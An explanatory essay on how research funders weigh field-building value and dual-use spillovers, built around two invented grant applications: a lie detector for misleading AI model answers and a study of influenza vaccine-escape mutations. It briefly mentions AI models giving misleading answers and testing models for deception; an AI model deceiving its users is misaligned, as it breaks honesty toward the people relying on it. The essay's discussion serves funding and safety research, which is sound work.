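# How grantmakers should weigh field-building value and dual-use spillovers when funding research

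## What a research grant does besides paying for a result

A research grant is money that a government agency, a foundation or a private donor gives to a researcher or an organisation for a stated project, without expecting repayment. Funders usually receive more applications than they can pay for, and they choose mostly by how much a project's result would matter and how likely the team is to achieve it. A grant also pays salaries, which determines what several people will work on for the next few years. It leads to methods and data that people outside the project can use. Other researchers and funders also notice who received money and for what.

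These effects make two funding decisions difficult: whether to pay for a project that will probably fail because the attempt would strengthen a research area, and whether to pay for a promising project if someone could use its methods or results to cause harm. Funders have faced both decisions in biology and in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

### Two applications

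Suppose a funder has $300,000 left for the year and two applications, both invented, that each ask for all of it.

Application A comes from a young area of AI safety where about forty people work full time. A postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students want two years to build a lie detector for AI models, a program that would read a model's internal activity and flag misleading answers. Their early version worked on one model and failed on the next. The funder's advisers put the chance of reaching the stated aim at about 5%, so A is a long shot.

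Application B comes from an established virology laboratory. The team wants to work out which mutations would let an influenza virus escape the antibodies that current vaccines produce, so that manufacturers can update the vaccine before such a strain spreads. The team has done this for another virus, and the advisers put its chance of success at 80%. But a list of these mutations would also help someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine.

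### What the money buys

The direct value of a project is the good it does through its own results, calculated as its chance of success times the benefit if it succeeds. EA Funds is a group of donor funds in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its guide, *Grantmaking approach*, gives the example that a 1% chance of $100,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000 are both worth $1,000 on average. A's low chance of success therefore doesn't rule it out, but its result would have to be worth sixteen times B's for the two to have equal direct value.

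Field-building value is the good a grant does by adding people, methods, institutions or standing to a research area, whether or not the project succeeds. If the lie detector never works but both students finish their doctorates and stay, a field of forty has become a field of forty-two. There are real cases of this kind. When governments set up AI safety institutes they needed hundreds of people with technical experience, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, many of the recruits had built theirs in fellowships and research programmes that grants supported. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and its main funder is also the largest funder of AI safety, so it is not a neutral witness.)

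How much of this a funder can take credit for depends on additionality, the share of an effect that would not have happened without the grant. If a university would have paid A's students anyway, the grant is mostly not responsible for the two extra researchers. EA Funds calls this replaceability. Levine (2019), in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, describes a less obvious version, which he calls fungibility. A well-funded organisation offers the funder an especially appealing project that the organisation would have carried out anyway, so the grant in effect pays for something else in its budget.

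High additionality can be a warning sign. If nobody else will fund a project, others may have already rejected it for good reasons, a problem that 80,000 Hours discusses as adverse selection. The discount also applies to harm as much as to benefit. If three other laboratories are about to publish the mutations that B would find, turning B down would prevent little harm.

### Where knowledge and people go afterwards

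B is dual-use research, meaning research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes in its entry on the subject that some writers reserve the term for work with both civilian and military uses. B might not count under that definition, because no military is involved. The entry's main example is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such work on influenza might reveal which strains to fear and give vaccine developers a target, but it might also cause an accident or give an attacker instructions. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, instead applies the term to all of science. That may well be right, but a label that fits every application can't help a funder choose between them. A funder needs to know how few steps separate a particular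 result from a particular harm, and how bad the harm would be.

A spillover is knowledge, a tool or a method from a funded project that people use outside its purpose. If a malaria group borrows B's technique to design a better vaccine, that is a good spillover. Good spillovers are a large part of the case for funding research at all. Coefficient Giving (2025) points out that even a large country captures only a small part of the returns on its own spending on early research, because those returns are so widely shared. *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, BlueDot's advice for people on a training course, gives an example of a bad spillover. A researcher builds a test of whether AI models can assist with dangerous biology, so that developers can find and restrict the ability, but someone with worse intentions could use the same test to pick the most useful model.

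*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. B contains at least three of the types the paper describes. The list of mutations is a data hazard. Even without the list, the finding that a handful of mutations is enough would be an idea hazard, because a capable laboratory could work out the details for itself. The third is an attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. An attacker faces a vast number of possible methods, and a prominent research programme on the weak points of flu vaccines shortens the search.

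A grant can also have a lure effect, which is a change in where researchers, organisations or money go because of the grant, either towards harmful work or away from it. Two other virology groups might see from the news of B's grant that vaccine escape attracts funding, and start their own, less careful projects without ever reading B's results. B could also draw people away from harmful work, by hiring a virologist who would otherwise have spent those years making a pathogen more transmissible. Similarly, A might bring a physicist into AI safety, or it might train a student to read the internals of AI models, and the student might then take that skill to a company racing to build stronger ones.

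### Who talks about lure effects

"Lure effect" is not a settled term in writing about research funding, but Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* uses the verb in roughly this sense. Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, had just given away $1.5 million after receiving 656 applications, and the essay lists what he had not expected. Under second-order effects, he raises both of the decisions that A and B pose. He asks whether to fund a project that probably won't succeed but lies near a field worth encouraging, in order "to build the field or lure other people in". He also asks what to do about a project that will do good but is "very close to something bad".

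Alexander reports that the experienced grantmakers who helped him mostly advised giving such considerations less weight, because weighing them takes too much foresight. A funder who can't predict whether a grant will work can't predict that it will move many people into a field. Alexander wasn't wholly persuaded. His impression is that the economist Tyler Cowen funds promising young people largely for what they may become, and does so successfully. Alexander recommended making a decision and sticking to it.

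The advice seems stronger for A than for B. To credit A with field-building value, a funder has to guess that the students will finish, stay in the field, do good work, and would not have come otherwise. Alexander also considered what else the money could do. At his figure of about $5,000 to save a life by preventing malaria, $300,000 would save sixty lives. With B, a funder can see that a list of vaccine-defeating mutations could be misused without having to predict anyone's career. A small chance of very large harm is hard to estimate, but that doesn't make it smaller. Alexander recalls one evaluator praising an idea for the many things it would let people do with viruses, while another gave the same description and added bioterrorism.

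Other writers have described parts of this phenomenon, but none of their terms covers people, organisations and money together. Bostrom observes that "secrets have a special allure", so a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may persuade an adversary to invest in it. He also describes a signalling hazard in which able researchers and their sponsors avoid an important subject because it attracts cranks and they fear for their reputations. A grant from a respected funder might bring them back, which would be a useful lure effect. Economists speak of public money "crowding in" or "crowding out" private money.

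### The funders

Three kinds of funder matter here, and they work differently. Government agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, rely on panels of outside scientists to judge applications.

Large foundations pay staff to look for people to fund. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the one mentioned most often in biosecurity and AI safety. By that month it had helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion. 80,000 Hours estimates that Coefficient Giving spent over $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. All donors together gave the field about $9 million in 2017.

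Small funds take applications from anyone and make modest grants to individuals and new groups. The best-documented is the Long-Term Future Fund, which made over 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds. Its managers announced in 2026 that they were shutting it down. Their lead explains in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders now run large programmes in the same area and that he and his colleagues have other demands on their time. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000, so A and B would be large requests for it. Alexander's programme is also in this group, and Manifund's *ACX Grants 2025* (2025) describes a later round.

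### How reviewers score an application

NIH has the most formal procedure of the three. NIH's *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025) sets out three questions that its reviewers have used since January 2025, which are whether the research should be done, whether it can be done well, and whether the expertise and resources are in place. Reviewers score the importance of the research from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and its rigour and feasibility on the same scale. For expertise and resources, they record only whether these are sufficient. They then give an overall impact score by judging all three together, not by averaging.

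If A and B were scored this way, ignoring that A has nothing to do with medicine, a reviewer might give A a 2 for importance and a 7 for feasibility, and B a 2 for both, so B would win easily. The two scored factors roughly match the two parts of direct value, which are the benefit if the project works and the chance that it will. The scale leaves little room for anything else. Reviewers may accept doubtful feasibility when the possible advance is major, which helps long shots a little, but only because of what they would achieve if they succeeded.

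The wording of the overall score does come close to field-building. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* defines overall impact as the likelihood that a project will have a "sustained, powerful influence on the research field(s) involved". A generous reviewer could count A's two students as part of that influence. But the criteria under it concern gaps in knowledge, new concepts and sound methods, and under the guide, reviewers judge the application as the applicants present it. A's application can't show where its students will be working in ten years. The 2025 reform also removed the separate numerical score for the investigators so that famous names would count for less. That aim is sensible, but the change moves the scoring a little further from people, who are most of what field-building adds.

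Misuse is missing from the score for a different reason. Harmful uses are reviewed separately, under their own rules. Reviewers do consider biohazards, which can affect the overall score, but they ask whether materials or procedures endanger laboratory staff or the environment, and whether the protection is adequate. B could satisfy them with good cabinets and careful technicians, whatever a stranger might do with the published list. Reviewers used to comment on work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly, but their comments could not change the score, and NIH staff now handle that check before funding.

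Foundations rely more on argument than on numbers. At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates a possible grant, typically for one to three months, and writes up the case for senior colleagues to approve. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes no panel or score. Staff often add a rough calculation of benefits against costs, though Hickman notes that they also weigh things that are hard to model, such as a grantee's leadership and track record. Staff can discuss both of the effects that the NIH score omits in a written case. Levine's list of questions for staff opens with the role a grant would play among the other organisations in its field, which is close to a question about field-building. The list gives less attention to harm. Staff must answer an imagined critic who expects the grant to have no impact, but not one who expects it to have a bad impact.

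Small funds reduce each application to a single number. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager studied each application and scored it from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund paid if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold was 2.9 in August 2023, up from between 2.0 and 2.5, because money was short. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gives made-up but representative cases. A $7,500 stipend to help a physics student move into AI safety was among the stronger ones. A $2,000 grant for a student to present a paper at a prestigious conference, whose research the managers thought was not very impactful, would have been funded only if the threshold were lower than it had ever been. The managers were evidently much more willing to pay to develop people than for prestige alone.

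*Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which some of the same managers run, lists "field-wide effects" among the fund's criteria. It also says the fund will screen out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm, including work that might greatly speed up AI progress. The fund therefore considers both effects, but it combines them with everything else in a single score. One manager might give A +3 because its science is hopeless but its students are excellent, and another might give B +3 because its science is excellent but its mutation list is dangerous. The score doesn't show these reasons, so they are recorded only if the managers write them down beside it.

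## Should a funder back long shots because they build a field? Two views

Application A, the lie detector for AI models, has about a 5% chance of working. Some grantmakers would consider funding it anyway, because the attempt would train two researchers and show a young field what doesn't work. Others would judge it by its direct value alone. If the research isn't worth $300,000, they would look for research that is, and if the field needs more people, they would pay for training. Nearly everyone agrees that fields matter, but grantmakers disagree about whether they can estimate field-building value well enough to let it change a decision.

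### Hits-based giving

The best-known defence of long shots comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) when he described its approach as "hits-based giving" in 2016. He judged grants by their average result, so he valued a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths as much as a certainty of preventing 500. He also suspected that philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on changing the legal profession without being able to predict whether they would succeed.

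Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for such successes shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea with both probably already has funding. He also wanted the person who knew most about a subject to make the decisions, since a large group tends to settle on something defensible and unexceptional.

These examples help A less than they might seem to. The Rockefeller Foundation and McCormick paid for results, and their grants look wise because those results were so large, but an estimate of direct value already includes them. Only the donors who set out to change the legal profession were clearly building a field. The examples are also all successes. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to answer the question in the title and offered $1,500 to get it done. Without a count of how often long shots succeed, a funder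 with ten failures can't tell whether the eleventh grant is likely to make up for them.

### Why early growth might beat early research

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to value field-building for itself. His 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, examines when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good. Early research on the danger itself suffers from what he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that the AI industry would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

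Work that grows a field, by contrast, is worth more when done early. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in others. This lasts until the field has reached most of the people who are easy to interest. Correcting a field's course is also most valuable early, before many people have spent years going in the wrong direction. Ord suggested that labour spent on either could be worth ten times as much now as later, though he offered these tenfold figures as guesses.

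He made an exception for some early research, because it can show whether a danger is credible, give a subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers, and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold together. A commenter on the essay said more bluntly that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. That seems to me the best reason to fund A instead of a recruitment campaign.

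The essay's advice was also meant for a limited period. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he recommended about a decade of growth and course correction before a shift towards direct research. That decade ended in 2024, so a funder who accepts his reasoning should now expect more from a project's own results than he did.

### Research of unknown difficulty

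Another argument for long shots is mathematical. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in 2014 how to estimate the chance of solving a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, even to within a factor of ten. He supposed that each problem has a difficulty D, which is the total spending at which someone solves it. Spending less than D achieves nothing. If people are ignorant enough about D, it is reasonable to treat every doubling between a lowest plausible figure x and a highest plausible figure y as equally likely to contain it. The chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches z is then

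ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Under this formula, going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much chance of success as going from $50 million to $100 million. In other words, returns are logarithmic. Once researchers have spent z without success, they can rule out all the values of D below z, and the chance that one more dollar will solve the problem becomes

1 / (z × ln(y/z))

To apply this to A, suppose that researchers have already spent $1.2 million on lie detectors of this kind, and that $100 million would certainly be enough to succeed. Another $300,000 then has about a 5% chance of success, which matches the advisers' estimate. If they had already spent $12 million, the same grant would have about a 1% chance, so long shots look best where few people have tried.

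Cotton-Barratt derived a similar result for whole fields. If a field's problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones, each tenfold range of difficulty offers about the same total benefit but costs ten times as much to work through. Returns may diminish more slowly in very young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Under a square-root rule, a field that grew from 40 to 160 contributors would have twice as many first-rate ones.

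The formula is a starting point for people who know almost nothing, and a funder who knows more should use what they know. When Covid appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, but a second million dollars was obviously not going to produce one and distribute it to billions of people. The result for whole fields also assumes that no single discovery dwarfs the rest, which is close to the opposite of what Karnofsky assumed, so a funder can't comfortably use both arguments for the same field. Neither formula includes A's students, so someone who cares only about direct value can accept all of this and fund more long shots because of it.

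### Betting on people

The argument about hiring depends most on the students themselves. Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, told donors in 2020 that employers are rightly cautious about uncertain candidates, because dismissals hurt morale and probation takes up supervisors' time. As a result, some people who would be excellent never get hired. A grant for a period of independent work gives them something to show employers, which can "derisk the grantee" even if the project fails. Gleave didn't think most people should work alone for long, and the fund usually expected more of applicants who came back for a second grant.

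The Long-Term Future Fund's past practice shows how far the argument went. In 2023 its managers described a common type of application, from a recent graduate of a leading university with some commitment to the field and an unconvincing research proposal. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, placed the typical case slightly below the funding threshold that had applied until that July, though signs of exceptional talent could lift it over. Projects intended solely to build the field could also be borderline. The fund's lightly fictionalised list of borderline cases from 2024 includes $50,000 for a group in Southeast Asia that had grown from 20 members to more than 250.

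Ryan Kidd applied similar reasoning in 2024 when he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings academics from outside computer science into AI safety. Kidd co-leads MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* he writes that some of the research PIBBSS supports has a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if more practical methods fail, and that AI companies and MATS already cover the practical side. He also wanted more of the people he calls Connectors, who join theory to experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. Connectors need one to two years to develop, which is longer than MATS's ten weeks and optional four-month extension. Few employers look for Connectors, but the ones who succeed often build organisations.

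Kidd said he hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants and thought his money made little difference to an organisation with a large budget and a track record, so he gave the minimum the project had asked for.

Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, makes the broadest case in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She argues that many people now joining AI safety research and policy organisations would do more good by founding or helping to start organisations that recruit and train others. She reasons that persuading an equally able friend to spend a career in the field nearly doubles what you would have achieved alone. *Building the field of AI safety* makes a similar case and describes the work as "badly neglected". Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so the phrase must refer mainly to a shortage of people willing to do the work.

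Bergal's team surveyed 329 people in 2023 who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. Bergal acknowledges that some respondents came through the programmes, that everyone knew who was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. The survey also can't show how many people went through the same programmes without going on to work in the field.

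The important point for A is that the top influences were groups, careers advice and events. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, got 3%, and most of its mentions were for its training courses. If these answers are any guide, a funder who wants more people in the field should pay for recruitment and training, and has little reason to expect a weak research project to bring them in.

Individual careers complicate this. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about three internships he did after university. He says the theoretical work in the first was more or less useless and the experiments in the second were not very impactful, but that he learned that year that AI safety was a real career. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research alongside his doctorate with a Long-Term Future Fund grant, joined MATS, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models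 for deception. He says the grant left him with "no excuse" for not trying. Bergal chose these stories because they turned out well, so they show that early opportunities can lead to careers in the field but are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### The case for direct value

Almost any proposal employs someone who will probably learn something. If a funder counts this in A's favour, it must also count it in B's, since virology laboratories train students too. Otherwise, anyone could use field-building value to excuse a weak project in a fashionable area. Field-building value should favour A only to the extent that it exceeds what the same money would add elsewhere.

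Funders can also count field-building value twice. Bergal's respondents could each list four influences, so a university group, a conference and a fellowship could all claim the same researcher. Their funders would together count three new researchers when the field had gained one. A single funder can make the same mistake by counting a new method in A's direct value and again in its field-building value.

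Karnofsky's approach makes such errors hard to catch, because he didn't expect to be able to justify every grant in writing. He did ask his staff to disclose personal ties and seek out the best counterarguments. That guards against favouritism, but if everyone expected A to fail, its failure won't teach the funder anything about its own judgement. The funder could partly fix this by writing down at the start how many people the grant should bring into the field, then checking five years later. The Long-Term Future Fund also limited the damage by being stricter about second grants, so a poor bet on a person normally cost it only one grant.

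Early members of a field influence it for a long time. In 2020, a Long-Term Future Fund manager suspected that founders' habits explain why machine learning and statistics became such different disciplines despite studying similar things. Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Bergal accepts that capacity building can misrepresent ideas, put off potential sympathizers, and give influence to people who make the field worse. She names Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency billionaire who was a major donor to effective altruism. She guesses that the good has outweighed the harm.

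This objection is stronger against weak researchers than against long shots. A project can have a 5% chance of success because the problem is hard or because the team is weak, and only a weak team is likely to pass on bad habits. It also helps if people can tell when a project has failed. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, replied to Kidd that she hadn't been entirely happy with its concrete research output after two years. She had seen attractive theories come to nothing because nobody had found a way to test them, and PIBBSS had since started to look for projects that could be connected to experiments. Kidd feared that this would make PIBBSS too conventional. I think Ammann has the stronger argument, because researchers who can't recognise their field's failures will train others to repeat them.

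Ord's point about nearsightedness counts against early research even when the researchers are good. If AI developers change how they build models, a lie detector designed for today's models may be useless even if it worked on them. The usual reply is that skills outlast projects, since a student who can study the internals of one kind of model can learn to study another. That is probably true of A's students, but it is less true of a specialist in a theory that the field abandons.

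Cotton-Barratt points out that an extra grant usually brings a solution forward rather than creating one that would never have existed. If a field is spending $3 million a year when it solves a problem, an extra $300,000 brings the solution forward by about five weeks. At $30 million a year, the gain is less than four days. Even small gains in time can be valuable, however. Assuming that nuclear fusion would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, he roughly estimated that each extra dollar of research would return $22. He also assumed that other funders wouldn't react to the grant, but in practice a grant may attract them for a few years and push them out later.

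An argument from September 2026 centers on how companies and governments react to a donor's spending. AI companies benefit commercially from some safety work because it protects their brands and prevents lawsuits. They will pay for it until another dollar spent on safety earns them no more than another dollar spent on making AI more capable. When a donor funds this work, companies can spend less on it themselves, and the total hardly changes. Public alarm has a similar effect. Accidents lead companies and governments to work harder on safety, but they ease off once accidents become rarer. On this reasoning, a donor who prevents minor accidents may achieve little, and may even do slight harm by delaying the alarm that would have led to a treaty.

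But the argument doesn't apply to ambitious research that companies have no reason to fund and that wouldn't prevent early accidents. Many long shots fit this description, so the argument favours them over safer projects. A is less clearly exempt, because companies would like to know when their models mislead customers and might well build a lie detector themselves. The argument is also only a model, with no data on how much companies cut their safety budgets when donors step in, so a funder shouldn't turn down a good project on the assumption that they cut them dollar for dollar.

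In 2025 a critic who had run an advocacy group on AI policy estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He saw little sense in paying for more research when the field already had about a dozen good proposals that nobody was drafting into bills or taking to legislators. He also complained that the main funders judged most governance grants without written criteria. His group had depended on such funders, so he had a stake, but his motives don't affect the point about proportions. His objection is to building the wrong part of a field, and a funder could meet it by training advocates. The objection is weaker for technical work, because advocates can't lobby companies to use a tool, such as a lie detector, that doesn't exist yet.

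### How much time is left, and how much money

Training pays off over years, so its value depends on how many years remain in which human researchers can affect how advanced AI turns out. Suppose A's two students finish when the grant ends. If ten years remain from today, they could contribute 16 years of research between them. If only three remain, they could contribute two. Now suppose that one in ten trained researchers leaves the field each year, and that there was an even chance the students would have entered it without the grant. The ten-year figure drops to just under six extra years of research and the three-year figure to one. The grant then costs either about $53,000 or $300,000 for each extra year, before anyone pays the students' later salaries. (These numbers are invented, but the ratio between them comes mostly from the time available.)

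Some people in the field do expect very little time. One commenter on Bergal's essay, who thinks AI will outperform top human experts by 2028, would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, begin useful work within a year of getting involved, though she conceded that the objection is partly right about secondary-school pupils. She is relying on her own observations rather than a count, but her reply is plausible for short courses and fellowships. It is weaker for A, because a doctorate takes up most of a three-year window.

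Automated research lowers the value of trained people in a different way. The commenter worried about how good AI systems are becoming at research. If AI agents can try hundreds of approaches to a well-defined problem, two more junior researchers working on it add less than they otherwise would. This could affect A, because building a lie detector is a fairly well-defined problem. A tester can check the detector's verdicts against answers already known to be false.

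However, many problems are less well defined, and a field still needs people who can notice a new problem and decide whether a measurement means anything. Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that capable newcomers can use AI models to make up for missing experience. The first claim seems too strong, since the field's advice depends on its research. But automated research probably shifts field-building value from people who run experiments towards people who choose them or get institutions to act on the results.

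Larger budgets favor the opposite view. 80,000 Hours puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. It also reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once the two companies go public. Just 5% of the lower figure would give AI safety almost $2 billion a year. Funders would then have plenty of money but few people who could use it well. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit unspent for another year.

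If returns are logarithmic, more money also reduces what the next research project can achieve. As budgets grow, a long shot in a busy area therefore loses direct value, while the people it trains become more valuable. Whether this rescues A depends on what the students go on to do. The shortages grantmakers describe are of founders and grantmakers, and a doctorate in interpreting the internals of AI models is a slow way to produce either. A funder who expects short timelines and large budgets should prefer quick programmes for experienced people over long ones for beginners.

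### When each view wins

Additionality matters most. If A's students would otherwise take ordinary software jobs, bringing them into the field could reasonably outweigh a modest shortfall in direct value. If they would have entered it anyway, the case for funding A depends entirely on the 5% chance. A funder can find out by asking the students and their supervisor what they will do if the application is rejected.

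The funder should also compare A with cheaper ways to add people. The four-month stipend in the Long-Term Future Fund's example is $7,500, so $300,000 would pay for forty people to try moving into AI safety. If one in ten stayed and wouldn't have joined otherwise, the field would gain four people, and sooner than through A. A can still be the better choice if its students learn something that a short programme can't teach, as Kidd argued about Connectors. Otherwise the funder should fund the stipends and judge A on its direct value.

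The case for backing long shots also depends on how long people stay in the field. It is strongest when the field has decades ahead of it and stable jobs for people who finish training. It is weaker when researchers depend on a series of short grants, because many will leave, some of them for companies racing to build stronger AI. It is also weaker if the need for human researchers may soon fall. With three years left, a funder should want A's direct value to come close to justifying the grant without counting its students' later careers.

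The quality of a field's work is harder to judge from outside. If researchers can tell a good result from a bad one, the staff of a failed project learn something and later funders can stop supporting poor work. Otherwise, each weak grant adds people who will go on to referee papers and advise funders, so the direct-value view is the safer guide even if the money is additional and the people stay. A does fairly well by this standard, because everyone involved could see when its early version failed.

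## What is known about whether grants build fields

Nobody seems to have run a long-term randomised experiment on whether funding young fields helps them develop. The evidence comes from histories of particular fields, studies of how scientists respond to funding, and tests of whether reviewers can recognise a good proposal. It is more encouraging about large, long-term programmes than about single grants such as the one for Application A, the lie detector for AI models.

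### Histories of young fields

For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories to learn how donors had enlarged small fields. He concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious methods and that these often work. The methods include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals for academic fields, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for advocacy movements.

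Bioethics is the case he studied most thoroughly. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment then raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on, and other scholars, many of them theologians and philosophers, began to work on them full time. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial funding for the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and started what soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971, the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

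Bioethics had a large effect on medicine. In 1972, none of the 94 US medical schools that answered a survey required students to take a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and they taught it from the bioethicists' textbooks because doctors had written none. Bioethicists also shaped early laws and court decisions. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

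He believes that the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, but also that the funders "got lucky" in how much it achieved. A history by Robert Baker, which he quotes at length, suggests that the luck was a lack of competing authorities in the United States. The American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience since 1903, so when judges and officials needed advice, only the bioethicists were prepared to give it. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional bodies had never stopped making ethical rulings, so bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities. The grants ensured that there were American bioethicists to consult, but did not cause the lack of other authorities.

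American geriatrics received far more money. By the early 1980s it had its own journals, textbooks and societies, but it was small for a country whose baby boomers would grow old. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to focus on the field, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid for new centres, doctoral students, research, and training for future trainers. It also worked with grantees to add geriatrics questions to medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools their own reason to teach the subject. Some grants disappointed, and Muehlhauser finds it hard to judge how efficient the spending was, but he has little doubt that it made the field grow faster.

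Funders of the conservative legal movement in the United States started badly. They paid for regional law firms, which became close to local businessmen who dropped their principles whenever these threatened their profits. In 1980, a report for one of the foundations criticised nearly everything the movement was doing. Many funders changed course as a result, and the firms they backed afterwards won important Supreme Court cases. The funders did better from the beginning with law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. One fellowship programme in that subject paid for 33 economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of them went on to academic posts.

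The movement's seminars and debates created professional networks that later helped to fill government posts and judgeships. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history of the movement Muehlhauser relies on, thinks this worked only because the networks were a by-product of discussions that people attended out of interest. This bears on A because, if Teles is right, training programmes can't entirely replace research worth talking about.

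### Two fields that hardly grew

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperature after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time Muehlhauser wrote, half a century after the practice began. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, has had steady advocates since the mid-1980s but little funding. The national nanotechnology programme that the US government set up in 2003 funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, and largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field of molecular nanotechnology.

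Advocates of both ideas wrote for the general public before doing much technical work, and the press gave them a lot of attention. This annoyed cryobiologists and chemists, some of whom wrongly believed that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The advocates were also dismissive of these neighbouring sciences, where they might have found recruits. According to one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, amended their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

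This would be a useful warning for AI safety, which also attracted public attention early and needs recruits from a neighbouring science. It would also favour A over another campaign, since machine learning researchers can respect a serious technical project even if it fails. But the account of the cryobiologists' behaviour comes from one side of the quarrel. A simpler explanation for the slow growth is that scientists looked at the central claims and didn't believe them. Muehlhauser says he is very uncertain whether the quarrels made much difference.

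The way he chose his cases limits all of these lessons. He looked for fields that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016 and that had good written histories. Historians write about fields that became important or failed in an interesting way, so there is probably no book about a foundation's grants that led to nothing. The cases can therefore show that the usual methods sometimes work, and roughly how, but they can't give a success rate. They also describe programmes of many grants over a decade or more, so they don't isolate the effect of one $300,000 project.

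### Moving scientists who already have a subject

Bioethics drew on scholars who were already familiar with moral questions. A funder that wants people to move further should expect to pay more. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for research on a topic it chooses and holds a competition for it, called a request for applications. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, used these competitions to study how far scientists will change direction for money. He measured how similar each competition's topic was to each scientist's previous work, then compared how much this similarity and the amount on offer affected whether scientists applied.

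Both mattered, but similarity mattered much more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A scientist whose past work was closer to the topic than 80% of other scientists' work was still very unlikely to apply, and nearly all the response came from scientists already doing work very similar to what the NIH wanted.

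This study has the strength of using what scientists did when real money was available, but applying for a grant isn't the same as changing careers. A scientist may win the grant, do the project and return to the old subject, or may describe existing work in the competition's terms. The study also covers established biomedical researchers, whose laboratories, staff and reputations are tied to one subject. A doctoral student has much less to give up. If it takes this much money to get established researchers to switch, there is a good case for paying people before they specialise, which counts in favour of A's two students.

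This is evidence against expecting A to attract established scientists from other fields. A grant for lie detectors might persuade a researcher who already studies the internals of AI models to apply for the next one, but it is unlikely to persuade a database specialist, however large the grant.

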